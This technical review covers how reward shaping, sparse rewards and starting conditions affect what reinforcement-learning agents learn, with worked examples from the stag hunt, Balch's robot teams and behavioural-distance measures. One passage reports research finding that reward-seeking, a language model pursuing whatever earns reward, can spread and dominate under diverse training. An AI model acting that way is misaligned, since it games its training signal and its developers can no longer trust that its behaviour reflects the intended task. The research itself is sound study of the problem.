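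Wiewiora's argument depends on equal errors producing equal changes in the estimates, which may not happen in neural networks. An update to a table changes one entry, but an update to a network changes weights that many states share, and its effect depends on the current values of all the weights. Two networks whose outputs differ by exactly Φ(s) will generally have different weights, so the same error changes their outputs by different amounts, and the outputs stop differing by Φ(s). The equivalence would survive if an engineer added Φ(s) to the network's output as a fixed offset, rather than choosing initial weights that imitate Φ. Other parts of modern training programs can also interfere, such as the rescaling of rewards during training, which Bahrpeyma includes among the things that a shaping guarantee has to survive.

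Shaping affects both the data a real learner gathers and how it learns from that data. Harutyunyan, Brys and colleagues (2014), in *Off-Policy Shaping Ensembles in Reinforcement Learning*, isolated the second effect in Mountain Car, where the car loses a point for every step it takes. They drove the car with random actions throughout and trained several learners on the same experience, so no potential could affect the data. One potential favoured positions further to the right, towards the goal, although the car has to back up first to gain speed. In the first fifth of training, the policy learned with this potential took about 379 steps on average, against 785 without shaping. In the last fifth it took 290, against 185 without shaping. All the learners should eventually reach an optimal policy, but stopping after these 100 episodes would have produced quite different agents from the same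 data.

### The stag hunt

When two agents learn together, one basin can be so large that nearly every run ends in it, even though both agents would be better off in the other. Tang, Yu and colleagues (2021) analysed this in the stag hunt, a two-player game, in *Discovering Diverse Multi-Agent Strategic Behavior via Reward Randomization*. Each hunter chooses to track a stag or kill a hare. If both track the stag, each gets a = 4. If both go for the hare, each gets d = 1. If they choose differently, the hare hunter gets b = 3 and the stag hunter gets c, a heavy loss.

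Both "stag, stag" and "hare, hare" are Nash equilibria, which means that neither hunter can gain by changing strategy alone. To see which one policy gradient finds, let θ₁ and θ₂ be the probabilities with which the two hunters choose the stag. The first hunter's expected payoff changes with θ₁ at the rate

θ₂(a − b) − (1 − θ₂)(d − c).

With c = −5 this is θ₂ − 6(1 − θ₂), which is positive only if θ₂ is above 6/7. The first hunter therefore becomes more likely to track the stag only if the second already does so more than about 86% of the time, and vice versa. If both start below 6/7, each makes the other less likely to track the stag, and they end up hunting hares.

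Tang and colleagues assume that both starting probabilities are uniformly random between 0 and 1. Both then fall below 6/7 with probability 36/49, so the chance of reaching the stag equilibrium is at most 13/49, or about 27%. Their theorem states this for any payoffs with a − b = ε(d − c) and ε between 0 and 1. The chance is then at most

(2ε + ε²) / (1 + 2ε + ε²).

This is an upper bound, because it counts every start with at least one hunter above the threshold as a possible success. If the hunters follow the exact gradient in very small steps, they reach the stag only when the average of their two starting probabilities is above the threshold. For c = −5 that happens with probability 2/49, or about 4%.

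| Loss c | Threshold | Upper bound from the theorem | Chance with very small, exact steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.857 | 27% | 4.1% |
| −20 | 0.955 | 8.9% | 0.41% |
| −50 | 0.981 | 3.8% | 0.07% |
| −100 | 0.990 | 2.0% | 0.02% |

Even these figures may overstate how often training settles on the stag. Policy networks often start with nearly equal probabilities for all actions, so both hunters would begin with a probability near 0.5 of choosing the stag, well inside the basin of attraction for hunting hare.

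Tang and colleagues also ran PPO, a widely used policy gradient algorithm, with ten seeds for each of the four values of c. The runs rarely reached the stag equilibrium, and did so less often as the loss grew. Ten seeds are too few to measure a small probability, since a strategy that appears in 2% of runs will be absent from all ten about 82% of the time, but the downward trend agrees with the theorem. In two gridworld games and the online game *Agar.io*, which also have several equilibria, standard policy gradient methods kept converging to an equilibrium with lower payoffs for everyone, even with advanced exploration techniques.

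A game with many equilibria may therefore have only one outcome in practice. Listing the equilibria gives the possible results of training, but the likely results also depend on where the agents start and which way the first updates push them. When one basin covers nearly all the starting points, restarting with new seeds is unlikely to produce a different outcome. Tang and colleagues found training on randomly altered payoffs more effective.

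A simple change to the reward can enlarge a basin. If each hunter receives the sum of both payoffs, "stag, stag" and "hare, hare" are still equilibria, but for c = −5 the threshold drops from 6/7 to 2/7. With the same small, exact steps, the chance of reaching "stag, stag" rises from 4% to about 84%. In more complex games, Tang and colleagues found that sharing rewards this way wasn't enough.

In the stag hunt, the two hunters end up alike, and the runs do too, so there is no team diversity or run-to-run diversity. There is run-to-run diversity without team diversity in a game where both players get 1 if they choose the same side of the road and 0 otherwise. The players in each run again end up alike, but the basins of attraction for "left" and "right" are equally large, so about half the runs settle on each side when the starting points are uniformly random.

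### Which traits spread during training

The replicator equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection, gives a simple picture of strategies that compete during training. Let p be the share of episodes in which an agent uses strategy A, and let R_A and R_B be the average returns of A and its only rival. Then p changes at the rate

p(1 − p)(R_A − R_B).

If A and B tie, the ratio of A to B stays constant and chance decides the outcome. Otherwise the ratio grows or shrinks exponentially. With the same advantage, a strategy that starts in 0.01% of episodes needs only about twice as long to reach half of them as one that starts in 1%. But the equation assumes that the agent tries the rare strategy. A strategy used in 0.01% of episodes has a 90% chance of not appearing in a batch of 1,000, and by the time it appears, practice may have made its rival better.

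The starting shares matter especially for language models, because reinforcement learning begins with a model already trained on large amounts of text. Separate runs from the same model begin with the same habits, so they vary less at first than agents with random weights. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* illustrates with a simplified model how the starting point influences later learning through "rich-get-richer" dynamics, in which traits that are already common gain the most.

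Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, examines why some traits of a model become more common during reinforcement learning. Its framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, quantifies the training pressures that drive these changes. The researchers verified it on several training set-ups and models.

One trait that might spread is reward-seeking, in which a model works out what will earn reward and does that. On a single task, a reward-seeking model can score the same as a model whose habits happen to earn reward, in which case the reward doesn't favour either. Training on varied tasks can favour reward-seeking. If a hundred equally frequent tasks each need a different habit, training strengthens each habit in only one episode in a hundred, but it can strengthen reward-seeking in all of them. *Physics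 of RL* finds in a toy model that reward-seeking can start out very rare and still dominate if training is diverse enough. The boundary between where it dominates and where it doesn't is nearly a straight line on logarithmic axes, so each tenfold drop in its starting probability means diversity must increase by roughly the same factor for it to dominate. If real training follows this pattern, adding tasks could make separately trained agents more alike in how they pursue reward, even as each learns to do more things.

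## How sparse rewards change the outcome

With a sparse reward, an agent gets no useful feedback until it happens to complete the task, so its first success can determine which strategy it learns. Some runs never succeed and produce agents that can't do the task. A shaped reward gives every run feedback from the first few steps. This lets many runs succeed that would otherwise fail, but because they all get the same guidance, they may end up with the same strategy. Both tendencies have exceptions, and most of the evidence concerns scores and failures rather than strategies.

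### The first success

Suppose a foraging robot could deliver objects by route A or route B, which are equally good once learned. An untrained robot delivers by chance along route A in 9 episodes out of 10,000, and along route B in 1 out of 10,000. If only deliveries earn reward, a run has a 37% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of earning no reward in 1,000 episodes. If each of the other runs learns the route of its first delivery, nine in ten of them learn route A. Out of twenty runs, a typical result would be 7 that learn nothing, 12 that learn route A and 1 that learns route B.

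Training for 5,000 episodes would cut the share of failed runs to 0.7%, but the successful runs would still split nine to one between the two routes. A reward for moving towards the bin could remove the failures much sooner. But if the first route also heads more directly for the bin, that reward might lead every run to take it. Designers who want agents that behave differently can vary the shaping, as *Zero Shot Coordination for Sparse Reward Tasks with Diverse Reward Shapings* does.

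The effect of a sparse reward depends heavily on how often the untrained agent succeeds. *Video Models Can Reason with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) trained models that solve puzzles by generating video, and in one test rewarded them only for a complete solution. On mazes, the success rate rose from 66.1% to 72.9% over 1,000 training steps. On FlowFree, a harder puzzle, it went from 2.4% to 2.5%. The training method compares several attempts with one another, so a group in which every attempt fails provides no training signal. With groups of eight, for example, a model that succeeds 2.4% of the time would fail on all eight attempts in 82% of groups. Partial credit for incomplete solutions would still distinguish between those attempts.

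### Failed runs that look like diversity

An agent that never earned a reward may still behave much as it did before training, when its weights were random. It will probably differ from the successful agents and from the other failures, so a behavioural distance averaged over all pairs of agents can be high even if every successful agent does the same thing. In the foraging example, the twenty agents form 190 pairs. Of these, 112 include at least one agent that learned nothing, and only 12 contain two successful agents with different strategies.

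Partly trained agents cause the same problem and are harder to spot. *Functional Graphs for Predicting and Explaining Goal Failure in Sparse Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026) trained agents to reach whichever goal they were given in an 8 by 8 environment. The runs differed only in their seeds, yet success in the final test ranged from about 0.26 to 0.67. Training success predicted test success poorly. One agent scored 0.39 in training and 0.67 in the test, while another scored 0.42 and 0.48. Differences in how these agents behave could reflect different strategies or just different levels of skill. Comparing only agents that reach the same score on the real task removes much of this ambiguity.

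A shaped reward can make runs look more alike than they are on the real task. In *MDP Playground* (2019), a set of small artificial test environments, agents had to complete particular sequences to earn reward. Rewarding them more often made learning smoother and reduced the variation between runs. But when the researchers switched off the extra rewards for testing, agents did worse than expected, and more runs scored about zero as the sequences got longer. Many of these failures didn't show up in the scores that included the extra rewards.

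### When a sparse reward is enough

Training can still succeed with a sparse reward. *Autonomous Diffractometry Enabled by Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained an agent to bring a sample to a target orientation for diffraction measurements. One version of the reward gave feedback on the direction and size of each move. The other subtracted 1 for every step and added 100 at the target, so it gave no feedback on whether a move had helped. Over five seeds, agents trained on the second reward learned more slowly but reached the same performance by the end.

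In *Revisiting Sparse Rewards for Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning*, Vasan, Wang and colleagues (2024) gave the agent a reward of −1 for each step until it reached its goal. The resulting policies could outperform those trained on dense rewards, even when both were scored on the dense rewards' own measures. With this method, four kinds of real robot learned from camera images within two to three hours. How often the untrained policy reached the goal reliably predicted whether training would succeed.

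Before a long training run, researchers can do a quick check by letting some untrained agents act for a while and recording how often they complete the task and how. If nearly all the accidental successes use one strategy, most trained agents will probably use it too, although a strategy that is easier to improve could still replace it.

### Few rewarded actions and late rewards

A reward can be sparse in two ways. Vastola and Rajan (2026), in *Spatial but Not Temporal Reward Sparsity Drives Slow Policy Learning*, call a reward spatially sparse if few actions earn much of it, and temporally sparse if it arrives only after a long sequence of actions. Guessing a four-digit code is spatially sparse because only one guess in 10,000 works, though each guess gets an immediate result. A board game against a weak opponent is temporally sparse because the result comes only at the end, even if many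 ways of playing would win.

Vastola and Rajan analysed a simple model in which an agent chooses a series of velocities that carry it to an end point. It earns a large reward if it finishes very near a target, and pays a small cost for effort. Let d be the distance between the target and the point where the untrained agent finishes on average. The unit of d is the effective size of the target, which is larger if the agent explores more widely. When d is well above 1, the time the agent needs to learn is roughly proportional to

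e^(d²/2) / d².

A small difference at the start therefore becomes a very large difference in training time. Under the exact formula, an agent that starts at d = 4 takes about 14 times as long to get within 0.1 of the target as one that starts at d = 3. An agent that starts at d = 5 takes about 53 times as long as one that starts at d = 4. If training stops at a fixed time, one agent may have mastered the task while another, whose initial weights were only slightly worse, seems to have learned nothing.

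Temporal sparsity did much less harm. Dividing the episode into more steps did not make the agent slower to learn to reach the target, but it led to a second phase of training in which the agent straightened its path. The main reward depends only on where the agent finishes, so only the effort penalty gives it a reason to straighten its path.

In these equations, differences between the velocities at different steps fade at a rate proportional to the penalty on effort. Without that penalty they would never fade, and each agent would keep the bends in its path that came from its random starting point. So in this model, spatial sparsity magnifies small initial differences and temporal sparsity makes them last longer. This applies to paths to a single target. Vastola and Rajan studied how long learning takes, not how agents choose between strategies.

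An agent can avoid the exponential slowdown by exploring widely while it is far from the target and less as it gets closer. The learning time then grows with roughly the cube of the distance, so starting at d = 4 instead of d = 3 only about doubles it. However, the model is much simpler than most real tasks. The agent can't react to anything that happens during an episode, and it learns the velocity for each step separately. Vastola and Rajan don't claim that their results hold in every environment.

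### When shaping adds variety and sparse rewards remove it

Suppose a room has three doors, but only one of them opens. A designer rewards agents for getting closer to the nearest door and penalises them for moving away from it. An agent that reaches a locked door is then penalised repeatedly as it leaves to look for the one that opens. Separate runs may end at three different doors, depending on where their agents first wandered. Under a sparse reward for leaving the room, every successful agent uses the door that opens. In this example, the shaped reward produces more diversity between runs, but mostly in how agents fail to leave the room.

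Extra rewards can also make every run fail. Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen (2026), in *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory*, tested this in a grid with an invisible path. An agent that steps off the path returns to the start, so it has to find the path by trial and error and remember it. They trained five kinds of neural network with memory, using ten seeds for each combination of network and reward:

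| Reward | Average success of the five kinds of network |
|---|---|
| 1 for completing the path | 14–20% |
| The same, minus 1/128 for each step off the path | 0% |
| The same as the first, plus 0.1 for progress along the path | 26–75% |
| The same as the first, plus a tiny reward for re-entering known cells | 2–7% |

According to Malegaonkar and colleagues, neither the penalty nor the tiny reward changes the best policy. But an agent that hasn't yet found the path mostly experiences the penalty, and every agent trained with it settled on a policy that never succeeded. Adding a bonus for visiting unfamiliar places solved the problem. The experiment measured success, so it doesn't show whether the failed agents also behaved alike.

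### Balch's foraging teams

Balch's foraging experiment, published in 1999, compared sparse and shaped rewards on the same task and measured both diversity and performance. Balch used Q-learning to train teams of one to eight simulated robots on a 10 by 10 metre field with five obstacles and 40 objects, half red and half blue. The experiment tested the individual delivery reward and the shaped reward, which each robot earned for its own actions, and also a shared delivery reward, which every robot earned whenever any of them made a delivery.

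Balch counted the objects each team delivered in ten minutes, with 300 trials in each of five randomly generated environments. He measured team diversity by social entropy, which is zero when all the robots behave alike and rises as the team splits into more groups of more equal size.

| Reward | Objects delivered | Team diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Individual delivery | About as many as the best hand-written team | Usually between the other two |
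| Shared delivery | Fewest | Highest at every team size from two robots up |
| Shaped | About as many as with individual delivery | Lowest in all but one case |

According to Balch, shaped rewards guide robots more uniformly, so they are less likely to settle on different solutions. Rewarding each robot for its own deliveries has a similar but weaker effect. Two robots that do the same thing in the same situation tend to get the same feedback, because each earns rewards only through its own actions. With a shared reward, a delivery by one robot rewards all of them, even if one is wandering and another is carrying an object at the time.

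Comparing the shaped reward with individual delivery isolates the effect of shaping better than comparing it with the shared reward. Individual delivery differs from the shaped reward mainly in timing, whereas the shared reward also differs in who receives it. Balch describes the results of the shaped and individual delivery rewards as statistically similar in the paper's abstract, so sharing the reward affected team diversity more than delaying it did.

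Some of the diversity may also have been left over from the start of training. The robots began with random tables, so the teams were initially as diverse as possible. A shared reward is a noisy guide to what an individual robot should do, so robots trained on one may have kept more of their initial random behaviour. That would explain both their high diversity and their low scores. It would also help explain why teams with higher diversity tended to deliver less, with a rank correlation of −0.96. Balch reports that all three kinds of team converged well, which counts against this explanation but doesn't rule it out.

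In Balch's *Learning Roles*, simulated soccer robots all began with the same table of zeros rather than a random start. Each team had four robots, and each robot could learn any of nine policies. The experiment used two rewards that depended only on goals. One went to the whole team, and the other went only to the robot nearest the ball when a goal was scored, with a penalty if the goal was against its team.

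With the individual reward, all 40 robots in ten separately trained teams learned the same attacking policy, even though the reward was sparse. A defender could expect penalties but hardly any positive reward, so the robots had little reason to do anything but attack. With the shared reward, the robots in each team took on different roles, but the division was much the same in every run: one forward, one or two goalkeepers, and one or two players who always tried to get behind the ball.

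These results show that teams can become diverse without different starting policies. After 100 games, the robots with the shared reward still changed policy 0.25 times per game on average, compared with 0.05 for the others, so learning wasn't quite complete. But in the teams that hadn't settled, one robot was switching between two of the roles. The diverse teams beat a hand-written opponent by about six goals to four, while the uniform teams lost by the same margin, so diversity wasn't a sign of poor learning here either. Balch suspects that diversity helps in soccer because soccer needs a team, whereas one robot can forage alone.

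The foraging experiment provides much less evidence about run-to-run diversity. In a test on real robots, Balch trained a single robot five times from different random policies, using the individual delivery reward. The five trained policies delivered between 7 and 10 objects in ten minutes. Their scores were fairly close, but Balch did not report whether the policies were alike.

### Do diverse teams cope better with sparse rewards?

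Bettini and colleagues asked whether diversity helps a team learn from a sparse reward. In their version of the Pac-Men task, four agents start where four corridors meet, with food at the end of each corridor. The longest corridor is three times as long as the shortest. The team earns 1 point when any agent eats a piece of food, and each piece can be eaten only once. Agents see only the cells around them and don't know their own position, so they all see the same thing while they search.

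The researchers set a minimum level of diversity for some teams and made the agents in others share one policy. Over six seeds, teams with a high minimum learned faster and earned more reward, and only they found the food in the longest corridor. Agents that share one policy and see the same thing tend to head for the same food, so their poor results are unsurprising. Agents that shared a policy but also each received an identifying number are a more useful comparison, because they could in principle have learned to split up. They still learned more slowly and earned less reward than the teams that had to be diverse.

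Diversity therefore helped with exploration in this task, but the task required agents to spread out. Bettini and colleagues didn't train Pac-Men teams on a dense reward, so we can't tell from this experiment whether diversity matters more when rewards are sparse. Moderate diversity helped in their soccer experiments too, where teams also earned reward for moving the ball towards the opponents' goal. Agents that shared one policy often crowded around the ball, which the researchers attribute to ball movement being the main source of reward.

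A sparse shared reward doesn't always make teams diverse. In a game of tag, Bettini and colleagues rewarded two chasers jointly for each step in which either touched the runner, and gave no reward for getting closer. The chasers could learn different policies, but both ran straight at the runner. When the researchers forced their policies to differ more, the chasers learned to cut off escape routes and corner the runner, and nearly doubled their reward.

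### What to expect from each kind of reward

None of these experiments compared how much separately trained agents differed in strategy under a sparse reward and under a shaped version of it. In *From Sparse to Dense*, Park, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained agents to control a robot arm and to navigate 3D mazes. They used a sparse reward, a potential-based dense reward, or a switch from one to the other. Switching from sparse to dense gave the best success rates, but those don't show whether separately trained agents used the same strategy.

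A direct test would train, say, thirty agents on the sparse reward and thirty on the shaped one, exclude those that fail the real task, and compare the strategies of the rest. Until someone does this, the claim that shaping makes separate runs more alike rests mostly on inference.

| Reward | Comparison | What to expect | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, early success fairly common | Separate runs | Agents can learn, though often more slowly | Measured in *Autonomous Diffractometry Enabled by Visual Reinforcement Learning* and *Video Models Can Reason with Verifiable Rewards* |
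| Sparse, early success very rare | Separate runs | Little or no learning in many runs | Little learning measured in *Video Models Can Reason with Verifiable Rewards*; the share of failed runs is inferred |
| Sparse, several strategies easy to find | Separate runs | Runs split according to their first successes | Inferred |
| Sparse, only one strategy pays | Separate runs | Successful agents are alike | Measured in soccer by Balch; inferred elsewhere |
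| Shaped, all guidance towards one strategy | Separate runs | Proxy scores vary less, and agents share a strategy | Scores measured in *MDP Playground*; strategies inferred |
| Shaped, with rival subgoals | Separate runs | Agents get stuck in different places | Inferred |
| Shaped, given to each robot | Team members | Diversity similar to or slightly below that with individual delivery rewards | Measured in foraging by Balch |
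| Sparse, shared by the team | Team members | Often more diversity, but not always | Measured by Balch in foraging and soccer; Bettini and colleagues found an exception in tag |

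## Measuring how differently agents behave

Comparing two sets of trained agents requires a behavioural distance between each pair of agents and a group measure of how varied each set is. Researchers have proposed many of both, and different distances can give different results even for which of two pairs is more alike.

### Comparing actions in the same states

The most direct comparison puts both policies in the same state and looks at the probability that each gives to every action. An average over many states gives

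D(π₁, π₂) = average over states s of D̃(π₁(·|s), π₂(·|s)),

where D̃ is a distance between two sets of action probabilities. Neither agent has to act for this. It is enough to feed recorded states to both networks and read off the probabilities, but that requires access to the policies themselves.

One common choice for D̃ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(p, q) = Σ p(a) log[p(a)/q(a)],

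summed over the actions a. If one agent goes right with probability 0.9 and left otherwise, and another tosses a fair coin, the KL divergence is 0.37 in one direction and 0.51 in the other. A worse problem is that it becomes infinite as soon as the first agent sometimes takes an action that the second never takes. For two deterministic agents, one disagreement in one state is enough.

The Jensen–Shannon divergence avoids both problems by comparing each agent with their average, m = (p + q)/2:

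JS(p, q) = ½KL(p, m) + ½KL(q, m).

The Jensen-Shannon divergence between two agents' action distributions is the same in both directions and never exceeds log 2, or about 0.69. But it reaches that maximum whenever the agents have no actions in common, even if their actions are similar. When agents choose among fixed steering angles, an agent that always steers 1 degree left is as far from one that always steers 2 degrees left as from one that always steers hard right.

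The Wasserstein distance, also called the earth mover's distance, does take the size of such differences into account. It treats one distribution as a pile of earth and measures the least work needed to reshape it into the other. Many robot policies choose each motor command from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and for one motor the version most often used is simply

W₂ = √[(μ₁ − μ₂)² + (σ₁ − σ₂)²].

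Bettini, Shankar and Prorok (2025), in *System Neural Diversity*, chose the Wasserstein distance partly because it stays finite when policies become nearly deterministic. For example, suppose two agents have mean motor speeds of 0.4 and 0.6, both with a standard deviation of 0.1. The Wasserstein distance is 0.2 and the KL divergence is 2. If both standard deviations fall to 0.01, the Wasserstein distance is still 0.2, but the KL divergence is 200. Since policies usually become less random during training, a rising KL divergence may only mean that both agents have become more predictable.

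The Wasserstein distance needs a sensible distance between actions. For discrete actions such as "pass" and "shoot", often the best option is to count every mismatch as 1. For motor commands, the distance depends on the units.

The states need as much thought as the formula. Balch (2000), in *Hierarchic Social Entropy*, imagines two foraging robots that differ only in how they react to blue objects. In a place with no blue objects, nobody watching could tell them apart. Balch therefore weights each state by how often the robots are in it:

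D(a, b) = Σ ½[p_a(s) + p_b(s)] × (1 if the robots choose differently in s, otherwise 0),

where p_a(s) is the share of its time that robot a spends in state s. In an illustration with made-up visit counts, both robots collect red objects, but one takes them to the red bin and the other to the blue bin. They choose differently in 6 of the 12 situations that can occur, so an unweighted average would be 0.5. With the weights it is 0.60. (Balch prints 0.55, because one of the six situations is missing from the sum.)

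Bettini and colleagues collect the states for their comparison by recording what the agents observe as they act. They avoid states that never came up in training, because a policy's output there may be meaningless. This works well for members of one team, who usually observe similar things, but it is harder for agents from separate runs. If one agent always passes an obstacle on the left and the other always passes it on the right, any state recorded beside the obstacle is unfamiliar to one of them, so the comparison partly measures the difference between a trained response and an untrained one.

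### Comparing the states that agents visit

Another approach ignores actions and asks where each agent spends its time. The state occupancy q(s) is the share of its time that a policy spends in state s, and one simple distance between two occupancies is

½ Σ |q₁(s) − q₂(s)|.

This measure compares how two agents divide their time among states. It is 0 if they divide it identically and 1 if they have no state in common. It needs only recordings of the agents' behaviour, so it works even when their networks can't be inspected. In a continuous environment, however, two agents almost never visit exactly the same state, so researchers have to group states for the measure to be useful. It also doesn't account for how far apart the states are.

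Fu and colleagues add that missing information. Their general formula is

D(π₁, π₂) = average over pairs (s, s′) of g(d(s, s′)),

where s comes from one agent and s′ from the other, d is a distance between states, and g is a function that rises or falls steadily with that distance. If g leaves the distance as it is and the pairing is the cheapest one possible, this is the earth mover's distance again, applied to states instead of actions.

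Three routes across the 5 by 5 grid show how much the choice of measure matters. Route A goes down, right, down, right to the centre and then right, down, right, down to the goal. Route B is its mirror image, with "right" and "down" exchanged. Route C follows the top edge and then the right edge. A measure that matches human judgement should put A closer to B than to C. The results below match those that Fu and colleagues report. The occupancy figures are not in their table but follow from the same routes.

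| Measure | A and B | A and C |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence between actions | infinite | infinite |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence between whole routes | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Share of visits at which the policies choose differently | 1/2 | 1/8 |
| Difference in occupancy | 0.57 | 0.86 |
| Earth mover's distance between cells | 5.7 | 11.3 |

The KL divergence is infinite for both pairs because A always starts by going down, while B and C always start by going right. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is at its maximum for both because the routes are not identical.

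Counting disagreements puts the pairs in the wrong order. A and B choose differently at the start and at the three other diagonal cells they share before the goal, so they disagree at half of all visits. A and C disagree only at the start, which accounts for 2/16 of visits. Even that figure relies on Fu and colleagues' assumption that A's policy would make the same choices as C's in the cells A never enters. If A's policy instead chose "down" in the three cells that C crosses on its way to the corner, the share would rise to 5/16, although A's route would not change.

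The earth mover's distance compares the seven cells between start and goal on each route. A and B share three of them. Each of the other four cells on A is matched with a different cell on B one diagonal step, or √2, away, so the total is 4√2, or about 5.7. A and C share only the cell just above the goal. Of the other six cells on A, four are one diagonal step from their matches on C and two are two diagonal steps away, so the total is 8√2, or about 11.3.

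Occupancy distance ranks the routes correctly here, but only because they overlap. Fu and colleagues also draw two routes that each share only the start and goal cells with the edge route. Both would be at a distance of about 1 from it, even though one also stays near the top and the other doesn't.

### The idle footballer

In a real task, an action-based measure can show a large difference between behaviours that look the same. Fu and colleagues give an example from Google Research Football, a simulator in which learned policies control the players. A player far behind the attack can issue arbitrary commands without affecting the game. If two teams of eleven differ only in this idle player's commands, which never match, a spectator would see the same attack from both. But the teams' combined actions would also never match, so the Jensen–Shannon divergence between those actions would be at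 its maximum.

An engineer could exclude idle players by hand, but that takes new work for every task. The problem gets worse when a training method is designed to increase the measure, because agents can easily raise it by changing commands that do nothing. Fu and colleagues saw signs of this when they added the players' actions to the states that their training method, SIPO, compares. With eleven players, the number of distinct strategies in a set of four agents fell from 3.3 to 2.3 in a counter-attack and from 2.7 to 1.0 at a corner kick. With three players, it stayed at 3.0.

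Fu and colleagues say the criticism may not apply to their walking humanoid, where the action space is small and actions are closely tied to states. Comparing motor commands is reasonable for a robot like that.

Measures based on states can mislead as well. A robot that patrols a ring clockwise and one that patrols it anticlockwise visit the same places equally often, so both their difference in occupancy and their earth mover's distance are zero. Joining several consecutive states into one, as SIPO does with the last four, fixes this because the joined state shows the direction of travel. The choice of units also affects the result. If a state lists position in millimetres and remaining health as a fraction, position will account for nearly all of the measured difference. Fu and colleagues assume that states list the positions of objects rather than the pixels of an image, where a moving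 cloud might count for more than a moving ball.

In football, they first measured the diversity of each set of four agents by its state entropy, an estimate of how widely the visited states are spread, based on the distances between neighbouring states. This gave a misleading result. One set had four distinct passing strategies and an entropy of 0.0378. Another set, whose agents were trained the same way except for their random seeds, kept passing to the same player but had a higher entropy, 0.0397. Replays showed that the extra passes went between players who stood close together and barely changed the state, while a different shooting position changed it a lot.

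They then counted passing routes instead. At each step of a winning episode, they noted which attacker was nearest the ball, dropped the steps when nobody was close to it, and removed consecutive repeats. This left a short sequence of player numbers, and they treated two policies as the same if their sequences matched. This measure is cruder than any of the formulas above, but it records the difference they cared about.

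### Behaviour descriptors

A passing route is close to a behaviour descriptor, a short list of numbers that summarises how an agent acts. Hedayatian, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Repulsive Population Policy Gradients for Behaviorally Diverse Reinforcement Learning*, work with descriptors of the form

b(π) = average over episodes of Σ γᵗ m(s_t, a_t),

where m is a list of signals recorded at every step, such as 1 when the left foot touches the ground and 0 when it doesn't. To locate agents in practice they divide each episode's total by its length. Without that step, an agent that fell over early would have a small descriptor just because its episodes were short.

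The distance between two agents is usually the straight-line distance between their descriptors. A walker with each foot on the ground 60% of the time has the descriptor (0.6, 0.6). A robot that hops on its right foot might have (0, 0.5), which is 0.61 from the walker, and a shuffler at (0.9, 0.9) is 0.42 from the walker. This measure takes little computation, needs only recordings, and produces numbers that people can interpret.

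However, a descriptor includes only what its designer thought to measure. If the hopper also waves its arms, these numbers will not show it. Averaging over episodes also loses information. An agent that hops on its left foot in half of its episodes and on its right foot in the others can have the same average as one that runs on both feet. Keeping each episode's descriptor would show the difference.

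The measured difference between agents also depends on the scale chosen for each descriptor. Hedayatian and colleagues put each descriptor on a scale from −1 to 1 and stretch the ends with the function log[(1 + b)/(1 − b)], so a change from 0.90 to 0.99 counts 13 times as much as a change from 0 to 0.09. This stretching makes sense if small differences near the extremes matter more, but otherwise it exaggerates them.

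### Playstyle distance

All these methods are hard to apply to video games, because two recordings rarely contain the same screen and useful descriptors may not exist. Lin, Chiu and Wu (2021), in *An Unsupervised Video Game Playstyle Metric via State Discretization*, train a neural network to assign each screen to one of about a million discrete states, so that similar screens can share a state. They then compare actions only in states that occur in both recordings.

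Let A and B be two recordings, and let W₂(A, B | z) be the Wasserstein distance between the actions that they contain in discrete state z. The playstyle distance is

d(A, B) = ½ × (average of W₂ over A's screens) + ½ × (average of W₂ over B's screens),

where both averages leave out screens whose state is missing from the other recording. Frequent states therefore count for more. By default, Lin and colleagues also drop any state that appears only once in either recording, because a single action says little about a habit.

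The tests covered seven Atari games with 20 agents per game, five seeds for each of four training algorithms. The method matched each new recording to the closest of 20 earlier recordings, one from each agent. The closest recording came from the same agent in 80% to 99% of trials, depending on the game, compared with 5% by chance. Comparing raw screens was much less accurate, at 15% in *Seaquest*. But shrinking the screen to 8 by 8 pixels with 16 shades of grey did slightly better than the neural network in *Ms. Pac-Man* and *Pong*, so it is worth trying first.

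The result shows that each agent has recognisable habits, including agents that differ only in their seeds. It doesn't show that the agents use different strategies, because an agent could be recognisable just from a harmless twitch of the joystick.

The distance is undefined if two recordings share no states. More commonly, they share only a few, and the distance can be misleading. For example, if two agents behave alike in the first room and then take different routes, the playstyle distance will be small because it compares them only in that room. Anyone who uses this measure should therefore report what share of the screens it covers. Lin's later dissertation, *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence*, extends the method to several levels of discretisation and to a similarity measure that goes beyond the shared states.

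### From pairs to groups

Most people want one number for a whole set of agents. Balch's social entropy starts by sorting the agents into classes that behave alike. If a share p₁ of them is in the first class, p₂ in the second and so on, then

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ.

Eight robots that split into two behavioural groups of 4 have a social entropy of 1 bit. If they split 7 and 1, it is 0.54 bits. The same formula measures the randomness of a single policy, but social entropy uses the share of agents in each group instead of the probability of each action.

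Social entropy doesn't depend on how different the classes are. A team split evenly into two classes gets 1 bit whether the classes differ in one rare situation or in every situation. When policies are complex, no two robots match exactly, so each robot is its own class and every team of eight gets the maximum of 3 bits.

Balch's remedy, hierarchic social entropy, repeats the sorting at every level of strictness. At level h, robots belong together if their behavioural distance is at most h, and H(h) is the resulting entropy. The measure adds up the entropies over all levels:

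S = ∫ H(h) dh.

Take three robots, two of them a distance x apart and the third 2x from both. Below h = x there are three classes and the entropy is 1.58. Between x and 2x there are two classes, with shares of 2/3 and 1/3, and the entropy is 0.92. Above 2x everyone is in one class. The total is 1.58x + 0.92x, or 2.50x. If the third robot moves out to 4x, the total rises to 4.34x, whereas at any single level between x and 2x the entropy would have stayed the same. (Balch's own totals are slightly lower, because the paper uses 0.811 for the two-class entropy.)

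Bettini and colleagues use a simpler summary, System Neural Diversity, which is the average distance over all pairs:

SND = 2/[n(n − 1)] × Σ d(i, j), summed over pairs i < j.

Here d is the Wasserstein distance between the agents' actions, averaged over recorded observations. They highlight two properties. If all agents are the same distance x from one another, the measure equals x however many agents there are. And if n agents divide equally into c groups, with no differences inside a group and a distance x between groups, it equals

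x × n(c − 1)/[c(n − 1)],

which falls as more agents join the existing groups. They count this as an advantage, because a team with four goalkeepers and four attackers has more duplication than a team with one of each.

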